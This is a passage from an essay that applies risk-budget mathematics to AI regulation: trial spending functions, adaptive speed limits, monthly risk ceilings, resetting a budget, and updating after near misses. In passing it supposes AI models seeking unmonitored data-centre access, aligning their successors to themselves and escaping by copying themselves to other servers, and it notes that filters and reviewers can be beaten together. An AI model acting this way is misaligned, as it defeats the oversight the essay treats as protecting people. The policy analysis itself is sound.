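|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 0.01% | 0.55% | 1.80% | 2.64% | 5% |
| αt² | 0.31% | 0.94% | 1.56% | 2.19% | 5% |
| Linear | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Pocock type | 1.79% | 1.31% | 1.04% | 0.86% | 5% |

A regulator could use the same table for a 5 percent risk budget over 20 years. Each column would give the chance that catastrophe happens in one five-year period. Unlike hazards, these probabilities add up exactly to 5 percent, because an irreversible catastrophe, like the stopping of a trial, can happen only once.

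Trial designers often prefer to spend little of their allowed false-positive risk early and more later. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) reports from experience that the O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function is the most common choice for trials with a single outcome. It makes stopping unlikely while researchers have little information about a drug's benefits and risks, and they stop early only if the effect is large. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) explains that spending little at an early check makes stopping then less likely, but the evidence is more persuasive if the trial does stop. Spending functions also let researchers add unplanned checks without exceeding the total allowed risk, which would help a regulator who wanted to reassess companies after an unexpected advance.

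However, trial statisticians know how much of their allowed error rate they are spending. They calculate the threshold for each check from the joint distribution of the test results, which keeps the error rate at the chosen level, as *Combining Covariate Adjustment with Group Sequential, Information Adaptive Designs* (2022) shows. Nobody has such a distribution for AI catastrophe, so a regulator would have to rely on assessors' judgments and could use up the risk budget without knowing it.

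Trials also measure time differently, usually by the share of the planned information that researchers have collected. A delay in recruiting patients therefore uses none of the allowance, whereas an AI model that stays in operation during a delay keeps using up the budget. Later research can also correct a false positive about a drug, but an AI catastrophe could be irreversible.

### Ceilings that respond to evidence

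Trial researchers choose the spending function before the trial begins. But an AI regulator would have good reason to revise its schedule, since companies and officials will learn a great deal during the period it covers. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what form of regulation works best when both are learning.

In their model, a company scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society, and it can't reverse the process. Information comes partly from using the technology more widely and partly with time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

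The regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company has learned and however large its appetite for risk.

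The adaptive limit stops a reckless company from going too far. A company that stays below the limit gives up some immediate gain to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Since the company is more willing to gamble than society is, this caution also serves society. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. Companies therefore can't expect to gain by waiting for the rule to change.

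This model supports letting ceilings move with the evidence, but it doesn't show whether they should rise or fall. It limits the scale of a technology rather than its hazard, and it has no cap on total risk. It also assumes that scaling up is irreversible, so the permitted scale never falls and bad news can only stop it from rising. AI companies can withdraw an AI model, at least until someone steals it or it escapes their control, so an AI regulator might want a ceiling that can fall below current activity.

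### The proposal for 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project makes the most concrete proposal for a monthly ceiling on AI risk. Its example limits each company to less than 1 percent existential risk a month. Outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees, and the government would use a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because a catastrophe can't be evaluated and put right afterwards.

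In the group's example, with three companies and a 40 percent total chance of takeover, the average risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month. Their combined hazard would then be 0.03 a month. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511, which the companies would reach in 0.511 / 0.03, or about 17 months.

But the takeoff takes 18 months even at full speed, and the purpose of regulation is to lengthen it. If the additional year that the US lead allows extends it to 30 months, each company's risk has to average about 0.57 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent. The group may have rounded this up to 1 percent. At 1 percent a month each, the total over 30 months would be about 59 percent.

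A limit per company also permits more total risk as more companies join. Five companies at 1 percent a month each would reach a cumulative risk of 40 percent in about ten months. At the same rate, three companies would use up a 5 percent budget in 1.7 months.

The AI Futures Project adds that the early stages of takeoff might be less risky than the later ones, so the highest monthly limit would have to be above the average. For example, if the three companies together used only 0.5 percent a month for the first 20 months, they could use about 4.1 percent a month (1.4 percent each) for the last ten and stay within the 40 percent total. This ceiling rises over time, unlike the fixed-fraction schedule.

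The group would also change the ceiling in response to China. It suggests starting from the level of risk the United States could achieve by acting alone. The United States could then reciprocate if China adopts similar regulation, or relax its limit if China speeds up. Because the ceiling would depend partly on China's pace, it couldn't guarantee that total risk stays within an amount fixed in advance.

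The AI Futures Project calls its 1 percent figure enormously high, but doubts companies could easily meet it. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for models that try to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. They would also need internal rules to make sure staff follow those plans.

Companies can comply with a risk ceiling in ways other than slowing down, which is an advantage over limits on computing power. They could use AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, pay for closer monitoring, or withdraw a model that they catch trying to align its successor to itself. But a monthly ceiling rewards low risk now and may not reward research whose benefits come years later. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates.

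### Rising danger under a ceiling

In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end, about 255 times as high. Even a constant ceiling therefore becomes much harder to meet as capability grows.

He studies a ceiling of 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. He chose this level because a company that slows down just enough to stay under it finishes the takeoff a year late, which uses up the whole US lead. A company at full speed would exceed the ceiling from month 13 onwards.

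Gan derives a minimum time that any company needs to meet such a ceiling, however it schedules its work. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. Step hazard can only add to this, so the company has to reduce the state hazard to 0.0492 or lower, a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.

The fastest possible learning puts all of the company's computing power into safety research. Because of diminishing returns, using 20 times the usual share produces knowledge only 2.74 times as fast. At this rate, safety knowledge grows by 0.236 a month, so one halving of hazard takes ln(2) / 0.236, or about 2.9 months. The minimum time is

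T = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / 0.236 = 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

Rearranging the work cannot shorten this time. The takeoff may last up to 30 months, which leaves a margin of about 13 months, but the company also has to use some of its computing power for development. Each halving of the final ceiling adds another 2.9 months to the time needed. The company could not reach a ceiling below about 0.0024 a month even if it spent all 30 months learning at the fastest rate.

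This makes the falling schedule described earlier impossible in the scenario. With a 5 percent budget and a yearly cut of 20 percent, the first year allows about 0.085 percent a month. The initial model carries a risk of 0.235 percent a month before anyone advances it, so it would exceed the ceiling on the first day. By the fourth year, the ceiling would be about 0.044 percent a month, and reducing the final model's hazard that far would take at least 37 months. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 5 percent risk instead of 75, the minimum would be about 21 months, which fits within 30.

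In *Risk Contracts*, allowances also shrink by a constant factor, and every generation of AI needs more safety work than the last. Under Gan's assumptions, each halving takes the same time because the company keeps everything it has learned. If the company had to develop its methods from scratch for every new model, the schedule would be much harder to keep.

### Learning first, then developing

A ceiling and a deadline can conflict even if the regulator sets both sensibly, because nobody knows how much protection safety research provides. Gan therefore calculates how productive the research must be for a company to meet both. If it is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum time doubles from 17.2 months to 34.4, which is longer than the 30 available. The company can meet both only if research is at least 0.57 (17.2 / 30) times as productive as assumed.

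This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves no computing power for building the models. To find a policy that does work, Gan proposes learn-then-replay, in which the company stops advancing for up to a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly, delayed by the length of the pause.

The second phase takes a smaller share of the company's computing power than it would have without the wait, because that computing power quadruples in a year. Research that once took 50 percent of the total now takes 12.5 percent. If the company puts the remaining 87.5 percent into safety research, it can keep learning almost as fast as during the first year while it develops new models at full speed.

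This version stays within the ceiling if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed rate. Restarting development at full speed brings back step hazard, which doubles the total hazard in the scenario, so the company needs one more halving than the necessary condition includes. The company also learns slightly more slowly during development. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed rate, nobody has shown whether any policy can stay within the ceiling.

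Customers lose service in return. The table compares three versions of the policy.

| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps the ceiling | Value of services lost over two years | Over five years | Probability of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Cheapest version that works at the assumed productivity | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
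| A year of learning, then the usual 5 percent to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

In the safest version, customers get nothing until the takeoff ends at month 30. Normal service then resumes with better models and far more computing power, so the five-year loss is much smaller than the two-year loss. The version with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of learning, then gives 21 percent of computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The version in the last row has only slightly more total risk than that one, but it exceeds the ceiling at the assumed productivity.

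Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be valuable even if the research itself didn't improve. A regulator who can rule out productivity below the assumed rate can keep both promises if customers give up about 4 percent of five-year services. If the regulator can only rule out values below 0.69, customers have to give up 13 percent.

The gap between the necessary condition and what learn-then-replay achieves becomes much wider if early research is less useful for later models.

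| Safety research | Productivity that any policy needs | Productivity that learn-then-replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity constant, all knowledge lasts | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Productivity triples during the takeoff | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of the early knowledge loses its value | 0.49 | 1.07 |

If half of the early knowledge fades, the policy fails at the assumed productivity. A better policy might succeed, since the necessary condition is easy to meet and Gan doesn't claim that learning first is always best.

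These thresholds don't depend on the 75 percent estimate as long as the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard. A ceiling of 0.0492 a month when full speed carries a 75 percent risk is equivalent to 0.0102 when it carries 25 percent, and 0.0018 when it carries 5 percent. A limit of 0.0492 is therefore less strict for someone who thinks AI is less dangerous.

### Which pauses satisfy a ceiling

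A company could also wait until its models make safety research more productive and then pause for a year. The best start date depends on the value of a month's pause, but a ceiling rules out some dates. The hazard must stay within the ceiling both before the pause and during it, while the current model keeps running. The company must also learn enough in that year to keep the hazard from every later model within the ceiling.

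Gan applies these tests to the earlier case in which productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades. Without a ceiling, the best pause in that case starts at month 9.2.

| Ceiling per month | Start dates that satisfy it | Best of these | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | None | None | – |
| 0.15 | Month 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 32% |
| 0.30 | Month 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 27% |
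| 0.50 | Any month up to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 27% |

At the strictest ceiling, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. With a ceiling of 0.15, a pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. In an earlier pause, researchers would learn too little that still works on the final models, and after month 15.8 the hazard has already passed the ceiling.

The 0.15 ceiling rules out the pause at month 9.2 because the hazard would be too high near the end. The company therefore has to wait longer than it otherwise should, which raises the total risk from 27 to 32 percent. A regulator could avoid this by allowing a higher peak in the last months if that lowers the total risk.

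### The total risk under a ceiling

A ceiling limits cumulative hazard only if there is also a time limit. With a ceiling of 0.0492 a month and a takeoff of at most 30 months, cumulative hazard can't exceed 0.0492 × 30, or 1.476. Gan can therefore guarantee only that the probability of catastrophe stays below about 77 percent, slightly above the 75 percent probability at full speed.

The simulated risk can be far lower than the ceiling allows, since a company's hazard may stay well below it for most of the takeoff. The safest version of learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity, and 8 percent at the lowest productivity at which it stays within the ceiling. A company that obeys the same ceiling, but does nothing about safety beyond its usual research until the ceiling forces it to slow down, has about a 64 percent chance of catastrophe. It reaches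 the ceiling in month 13 and stays there for the next 17 months, which alone adds about 0.83 to cumulative hazard.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling can increase the total probability of catastrophe, because the lower monthly hazard lasts for many more months. At half the assumed productivity, the company that slows down only when it must takes 25 months longer than at full speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 82 percent. At a quarter, it takes 52 months longer and the probability rises to 95 percent.

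These increases assume that full speed would still carry a 75 percent risk. If weaker research made full speed more dangerous too, the same ceiling would lower the probability at half productivity from about 94 to 88 percent, but it would take almost 33 months longer. In both cases, the company misses the deadline by a wide margin. By contrast, rules that fix how a company divides its computing power set the dates in advance, and uncertainty about safety research affects only the risk.

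A cumulative budget would limit total risk directly and allow schedules that an even ceiling forbids. A 5 percent budget spread evenly over a 30-month takeoff permits a hazard of 0.0017 a month, and no company in the scenario could reduce the final model's hazard that far in time. The safest version of learn-then-replay would exceed that ceiling, because its hazard reaches about 0.006 a month at the end, but it uses only about two fifths of the total budget.

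But the budget still has the same deadline. In the model, this version stays within 5 percent only if safety research is at least about 0.78 times as productive as assumed, compared with 0.69 for the 0.0492 ceiling. Below 0.78, the company would need more than a year of extra time or a different policy.

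## Does surviving a year restore the budget?

Suppose a country accepts a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe over 20 years. After ten years, assessors estimate that companies have used 6 percent, but no catastrophe has happened. Someone could argue that the country therefore has its full 10 percent again. A commenter on *Risk Contracts* took that view in 2016.

### What survivors have left

Under the original terms, the chance of catastrophe over all 20 years has to stay at 10 percent, as judged at the start. Four percentage points remain, but companies can use them only if society survives the first decade, which had a 94 percent chance. Survivors may therefore accept a risk of

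0.04 / 0.94 = 0.0426, or 4.26 percent.

Cumulative hazard gives the same answer. The budget allows 0.1054 and companies have used 0.0619, which leaves 0.0435, or 4.26 percent when converted back. Subtracting the percentages would leave 4 percent, which is slightly too strict. The error grows with larger percentages. If a country had used 50 points of a 60 percent budget, its survivors would have 20 percent left, not the 10 percent that subtraction gives.

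Engineers who plan for automated systems budget risk in a similar way. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) divides a limit on the total probability of failure among the constraints a system has to satisfy. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), Chow and Pavone carry the remaining allowance, which they call the risk-to-go, forward from step to step. At each step, the planner chooses an action and an allowance for every situation that might follow. If catastrophe counts as 1 and survival as 0, the risk of the step plus the average allowance for what follows has to stay within the current allowance. In the example, 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0426 = 0.10.

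The later allowances don't all have to be equal. If safety research is as likely to go well as badly in the first decade, the planner could decide in advance to allow 6.5 percent afterwards in one case and 2 percent in the other. The average is still about 4.26 percent. The planner can therefore respond to events without raising the total, as long as the responses are balanced beforehand.

### What renewal adds up to

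If each decade gets a fresh 10 percent budget, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 65 percent. With a fresh 1 percent every month, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 45 percent in five years. Risk accumulates the same way in engineering. *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* (2016) cites the example of a hydroelectric reservoir. Its best operating plan had a 90 percent chance of keeping the water level within limits in each interval, but only a 32 percent chance of doing so over the whole period.

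A regulator could also renew a budget without meaning to. If officials redraw a 20-year schedule every January and start again from year 1, companies get the first-year allowance every year. The table shows the result for a 5 percent budget, using the schedules from earlier sections.

| Schedule | Hazard allowed in year 1 | Probability of catastrophe after 20 years if officials keep to the schedule | If they restart it every year |
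|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.26% | 5% | 5% |
| Front-loaded | 0.62% | 5% | 11.6% |
| Falling by 20% a year | 1.03% | 4.9% | 18.5% |
| Back-loaded | 0.14% | 5% | 2.7% |

Restarting most undermines schedules that allow more risk early, because companies never reach the stricter years. A back-loaded schedule stays at its strict early limits, so companies use only about half of the budget. Officials who keep restarting the even schedule for a century would allow a 23 percent chance of catastrophe, even though restarting seems to leave that schedule unchanged.

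This question arises when a budget's period ends, even if nobody has reset the budget. As with annual ceilings, the total risk is limited if the budgets shrink fast enough. If the first decade's budget is 10 percent and each later decade's budget is half the previous one, the total never exceeds about 19 percent.

### Is past risk a sunk cost?

Someone who weighs only future risks and benefits has no reason to count the risk taken in the first decade. If a training run's benefits justify a 1 percent risk, they justify it whether the previous ten years were safe or dangerous. Turning the run down wouldn't undo any of the earlier danger. Binder's rule for deploying a superintelligent system likewise ignores how much danger humanity has already survived.

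Decision theorists have debated a similar case, an example by Moshe Haviv that Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) discuss in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. A process has an even chance of entering either of two branches. In the first, bad states occur 20 percent of the time whatever the planner does. In the second, the planner can choose an option that pays $10 a step or one that pays $20 a step but leads to bad states 10 percent of the time. The expected frequency of bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent.

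Judged from the start, the $20 option breaks the 12.5 percent limit, because the average of 20 and 10 percent is 15 percent. Judged from the second branch, the same option seems to comply, because only the 10 percent is counted. Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still best if the planner accepts that the first branch has used up part of the limit. That leaves only 5 percent for the second branch, so the planner has to take the $10 option.

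They also think the complaint about this answer is legitimate, because the planner gives up $10 a step because of a branch that can no longer happen. They cite Alexander Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios already known to be impossible. The 4.26 percent limit violates that principle, since it is lower than 10 percent only because of a first-decade catastrophe that the survivors know didn't happen.

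However, the planner in Haviv's example did not control the first branch, and Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the planner controls. A society does control how much AI risk it accepts in the first decade. If it chose to use 6 of its 10 points then, it did so knowing that less would remain.

The main argument for counting past risk is that a limit doesn't cap total risk if each period may reset it. Suppose the limit is 10 percent over two decades that offer equal benefits, so the best plan allows about 5.1 percent in each. If officials in the second decade instead allow another 10 percent, the total rises to 14.6 percent. If the first officials expect this, they can keep the total at 10 percent only by allowing no risk in their own decade.

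A cap on total risk is useful because some generations of officials may weigh benefits and harms incorrectly. Companies and their customers receive many of the benefits soon, while a catastrophe would also harm people who never agreed to the risk. A promise to keep the total below 10 percent means little to those people if officials can restart the count whenever they choose.

Survival provides some evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 10 percent. After one safe year, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 to 48 percent, and after ten safe years it falls to 28 percent. This evidence could justify a lower estimate of future risk, which would let companies do more within the same remaining budget. But it is much weaker evidence about models far more capable than those society has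 already survived.

### When planners want to change the schedule

Planners may have good reason to revise a schedule if new information changes the expected risks or benefits. It is harder to say whether they will want to change it when nothing unexpected has happened. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) calls a series of decisions dynamically consistent if the plan that was best at the start is still best when someone solves the problem again later.

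Ordinary planning problems under uncertainty have this property. Carpentier and colleagues show that these problems can lose it when the planner adds a limit on the probability of a bad outcome and restates the same limit at every later date. They call that a naive way to model the later problems. The problem becomes consistent again if the planner also tracks the probability of each possible state under the original plan. That is usually far too much information to compute with. For the simplest AI budget, however, it is one number, the 6 percent chance that catastrophe would already have happened.

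Another way to stay consistent is to set a fixed penalty for catastrophe. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, study systems that must stay safe for an entire run with at least a given probability. They subtract a penalty from the planner's score if the system ever fails, and look for the smallest penalty that keeps the total risk within the limit. Once the penalty is set, the planner's choices depend on the system's current state and whether it has failed, but not on how much risk has already been taken.

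Survivors can therefore keep the original schedule either by counting the risk already taken and accepting that 4.26 percent remains, or by ignoring the past and using the original planner's penalty. Without new information, both approaches lead to the same decisions for the rest of the 20 years. Survivors who reset the limit to 10 percent will want to take more risk whenever the original limit was restricting them. In practice, nobody knows the right penalty for an AI catastrophe, and the penalty limits total risk only over the period it was calculated for.

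Planners may also want to depart from the schedule to be more careful. A limit on total risk can permit very dangerous behaviour in unlikely situations, because those situations add little to the total. For example, a plan with a 10 percent limit could let companies do whatever they like during an international crisis that has a 3 percent chance of happening. Even if that made catastrophe certain in the crisis, it would use only 3 percentage points of the budget. Officials in that crisis would have good reason to abandon the plan.

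Schmid and colleagues call this kind of behaviour controversial for many applications. In one of their examples, a fishery tries to maximise its catch over 100 periods with at least a 75 percent chance that the stock always stays above a level from which it would almost never recover. When the risk of collapse becomes high, the best policy is to try to catch whatever fish remain. The total catch under this policy is 130 units, compared with 122 under a method that penalises every period spent below the safe level.

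The best policy can also require a random choice at the start. If a cautious plan carries a 4 percent risk and a permissive one 16 percent, tossing a coin to choose between them meets a 10 percent limit. But if the coin selects the permissive plan, everyone faces a 16 percent risk. Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits systems that restart from the same point many times. Humanity can't restart after an irreversible catastrophe, so an AI budget needs ceilings that also limit risk in unlikely situations.

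Chow and Pavone give an even stranger example, using a limit on how much total losses may vary. A planner has an even chance of losing 0 or 10 in the first stage. The plan keeps the total at exactly 20 in both cases, so a planner who loses nothing at first deliberately loses 20 later. A limit on the probability of catastrophe doesn't reward deliberate losses, but the example shows that a plan can satisfy a limit set at the start and still not be sensible.

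### Would Bostrom's model postpone launch forever?

Bostrom's model has no cap on total risk, but a similar question arises when someone reruns it every year. The model counts only people alive at the time, and their average remaining life stays at 40 years because younger people replace those who die. The objection is that the result will therefore be the same every year. If the optimal delay is three years today, it seems that it will still be three years next year, and the launch will never happen.

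The objection fails if safety research makes progress, because the risk is then lower at each recalculation. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. In the simple version of the model, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years. After the first year, the risk is 45 percent and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. The launch date stays the same because the 19 percent threshold doesn't change.

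The objection holds if people keep expecting progress that never arrives. If the risk is still 50 percent next year, perhaps because systems have become harder to control as quickly as safety methods have improved, the model's recommended delay will again be 9.4 years. If this happens every year and people never correct their forecast, they will postpone the launch forever.

Correcting the forecast can lead to a worse result than the delay. If researchers conclude that the risk will fall by only 1 percent a year, the threshold rises to 69 percent, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent. If they expect no progress at all, the best choice is to launch at any risk below about 97 percent. Above that level, it is never to launch, which Bostrom acknowledges as a special case. A 10 percent risk budget would rule out a launch at 50 percent, however little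 progress the researchers expected.

New evidence can also justify a longer wait without inconsistency. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If researchers could run one test immediately, a pass would lower the average risk estimate from 50 to 20 percent and a failure would raise it to 80. With progress of 10 percent a year and no further tests, the best wait would be about half a year after a pass and about 14 years after a failure.

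The best policy sets in advance how long to wait after each possible set of results, so rerunning the policy doesn't create a new reason for delay. Repeated failures may still postpone a launch for a long time, as they should if the system is dangerous. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

The changing population has a smaller effect. As the people alive at the start age, their risk of death rises, and they would prefer an earlier launch. At a mortality of 5 percent a year, the threshold would be 32 percent instead of 19. Counting younger people as they arrive therefore delays the launch beyond what the original group would want by then, but not indefinitely, as long as the risk keeps falling.

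### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In the model behind Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, the best timing depends on how people learn. Learning by doing means scaling up a technology to see what happens. Nobody can reverse the scaling, so it may commit society to something dangerous. Learning by waiting at the present scale delays the benefits.

Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being good and a 40 percent chance of being bad. At full scale, it brings society one unit of benefit a year if it is good and one unit of harm a year if it is bad. The table gives the expected benefit over two years, assuming that a year of learning reveals which it is.

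| Choice in the first year | If people learn by waiting | If they learn only by use |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One tenth of full scale | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| No use | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Starting at full scale has an expected benefit of 0.20 in the first year alone. Waiting is still better if time reveals whether the technology is bad, because society can then stop if it is. If people learn only by use, a small trial is best because it provides the same information while leaving most of the decision open. A trial is less attractive if the dangers show up only at full scale. If society could withdraw the technology, starting at full scale would be best whether people learn by waiting or by use, and it would be worth 0.80.

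Earlier economic research mostly studied one kind of learning at a time. Koh and Sanguanmoo list Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024) as a model of learning by waiting, and a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who wrote the takeoff model) on learning about the harms of AI as a model of learning by doing. If information arrives with time, slower adoption lets society learn more before it commits. If information comes from use, some early adoption is worthwhile, and fast adoption may be too if society can reverse it.

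Both kinds of learning probably matter for AI, and they may depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a side effect may become visible only after enough time at a large enough scale, and that new evidence can change how earlier evidence should be interpreted. A company that scales up quickly may therefore learn less from each stage than we would expect from the amount of testing it does. They also extend the model to cases where people can make a bad technology good over time, though doing so is harder at larger scales. In those cases, waiting gives society time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

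Their adaptive speed limit is the path that the regulator would choose itself, so in any period a company may scale up to that path but not beyond it. An earlier paper of theirs, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed a hard quota on experiments and a fixed tax on risky research, whereas the speed limit needs no tax.

The policy is robust because even its worst case is as good as direct control. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than to choose the path directly. If the company knows more or likes risk more, the result is on average at least as good as direct control. The guarantee depends on the regulator soundly judging the evidence it sees.

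The policy is also time-consistent. Whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't find a replacement that is at least as good in every case it still considers possible and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways other policies can fail this test. A company might stop or continue to influence the next rule. The regulator might learn that a scenario that justified the old rule is impossible. Or the regulator might lose the will to enforce a rule once the technology has reached a larger scale.

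The adaptive limit avoids these problems partly because the regulator considers only the future. For the same reason, the limit doesn't cap total risk. If a 1 percent annual risk seems worthwhile at every review, the regulator will keep allowing it. Adding a 10 percent budget would change the problem, because a regulator with 4.26 percent left might prefer to reset it to 10 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof of time-consistency doesn't cover that case, so lawmakers who want the budget to last would have to make it hard for later regulators to reset.

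## How should a near miss change the budget?

Suppose a regulator has a 5 percent risk budget for 20 years. In the third year, an AI system escapes its developer's control and copies itself to other companies' servers, but engineers shut it down before it does lasting harm. Assessors had estimated the hazard of this kind of work at 0.2 percent a year, but after the escape they think it was 0.6 percent all along.

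Companies used 0.018 of cumulative hazard in those three years, not the 0.006 that the regulator recorded, so 0.033 of the budget remains instead of 0.045. The same work will also keep using up the budget three times as fast as the regulator assumed. Under the old figures, the budget would have lasted more than 22 more years, but with both corrections it lasts five and a half. Most of the change comes from the higher rate, since the budget would last only seven and a half years even without the correction for past years. To make the budget last for the 17 years left, companies would have to cut this work by about two thirds or make it safer.

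The regulator might also want to lower the 5 percent limit, but it would need a reason other than new evidence of danger. Such evidence changes the estimates of past and future risk, whereas the limit reflects how much risk society will accept. If the regulator halves the limit because AI has turned out to be more dangerous, it counts the same evidence twice, and the remaining budget lasts little more than a year. The evidence doesn't justify raising the limit either, even if companies' plans no longer fit within the budget.

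The limit should change if people's values or the stakes change. An escape might show that a catastrophe would be worse than lawmakers had assumed, or it might make voters realise that they never wanted to accept a 5 percent chance of one. Officials would have to distinguish that realisation from a belief that the true chance is higher than 5 percent. Because AI is now estimated to be riskier, a 5 percent limit also allows less of it than before. If lawmakers chose 5 percent by weighing benefits against danger, they could reasonably redo the calculation.

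Corrections should work in both directions. If later evidence shows that assessors overestimated the hazard, the regulator should credit the difference to the account. The credit must be based on a better estimate of the risk, not merely on the fact that society has survived.

### Updating on three near misses in a year

Bayes's rule can be used to update the estimated hazard after a near miss. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that near misses happen at random at an unknown average rate, which assessors first estimate at 0.5 a year, and that 1 percent of them would escalate into catastrophe. The hazard is then 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 a year, and a 5 percent budget lasts 0.0513 / 0.005, or about 10 years.

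Assessors also have to decide how firmly to hold their first estimate. A convenient way to express this is a gamma distribution, a curve over the possible rates with two parameters, a shape a and a rate b. Its average is a / b. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 2, the average is 0.5, and the assessors' opinion carries about as much weight as one near miss observed in two years. After n near misses in t years, the estimate becomes

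(a + n) / (b + t).

Three near misses in the first year raise the estimated near-miss rate to (1 + 3) / (2 + 1), or 1.33 a year. The hazard rises to 0.0133, and the budget lasts about 4 years, including the first, instead of 10. The table shows the results for other counts.

| Near misses in the first year | Chance of this count, judged beforehand | New estimate per year | How long a 5% budget lasts from the start |
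|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.33 | 15.4 years |
| 1 | 22% | 0.67 | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 7% | 1.00 | 5.1 years |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.33 | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.00 | 2.6 years |

The most likely outcome in the first year is no near misses, which lowers the estimate by a third. Averaged over all possible numbers of near misses, the new estimate is still 0.5. A regulator who raises the estimate after every near miss but never lowers it after a year without one will overstate the hazard, and one who does the opposite will understate it.

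The size of the change depends on the evidence behind the first estimate. If the evidence for the estimate of 0.5 a year were equivalent to ten near misses in 20 years, three in one year would raise it only to 0.62, and the budget would last more than eight years. Advanced AI is so new that assessors have little reason to hold any first estimate that firmly.

The regulator also has to choose how to charge the bad year to the budget. The calculation above gives a charge of 0.0133, because the formula treats some of the cluster as bad luck. Alternatively, the regulator could charge 1 percent for each near miss and nothing for quiet years. The charge for the bad year would then be about 0.030, almost three fifths of the budget. If the 1 percent figure is right, the two methods should give the same total on average over a long period. But a regulator who charges per near miss in bad years and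 by the estimated rate in quiet ones would charge too much.

### When a near miss is evidence of safety

So far, the calculation has held the chance of escalation at 1 percent. But each near miss that stopped short is also some evidence that safeguards work. If the 1 percent figure carries the weight of w earlier near misses, then n more that don't escalate reduce it to

0.01 × w / (w + n).

If the initial figure for the chance of escalation is worth 100 earlier near misses, three near misses lower that chance only to 0.97 percent, and the budget still lasts about 4 years. With a weight of 10, the chance falls to 0.77 percent and the budget lasts 5 years. With a weight of 1, the chance falls to 0.25 percent, which more than offsets the higher rate of near misses. The budget then lasts 15 years, longer than under the first estimate.

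The two effects balance when the weight is about 1.8. The bad year is therefore alarming to anyone with a moderately firm opinion about the safeguards, but it can reassure someone who knew almost nothing about them. People who agree on the facts of an incident may therefore disagree about whether it was good or bad news.

This reassurance is justified only if safeguards stopped the event. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past a filter and then a human reviewer, and each has failed in one of ten tests. If they fail independently, the estimated chance that a dangerous action gets past both is 1 percent. If an action then passes the filter but the reviewer catches it, the filter has failed in two of 11 cases and the reviewer in one of 11, so the estimate rises to 1.65 percent. If the filter had caught the action, the estimate would have fallen to 0.91 percent.

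How far a near miss progressed matters as much as the fact that it stopped. The risk estimate should rise by more if the same trick might get past both a filter and a reviewer, because the two would then tend to fail together. A safeguard that stops today's models might fail against later ones, so past successes deserve less weight as capability grows.

### How nuclear regulators price near misses

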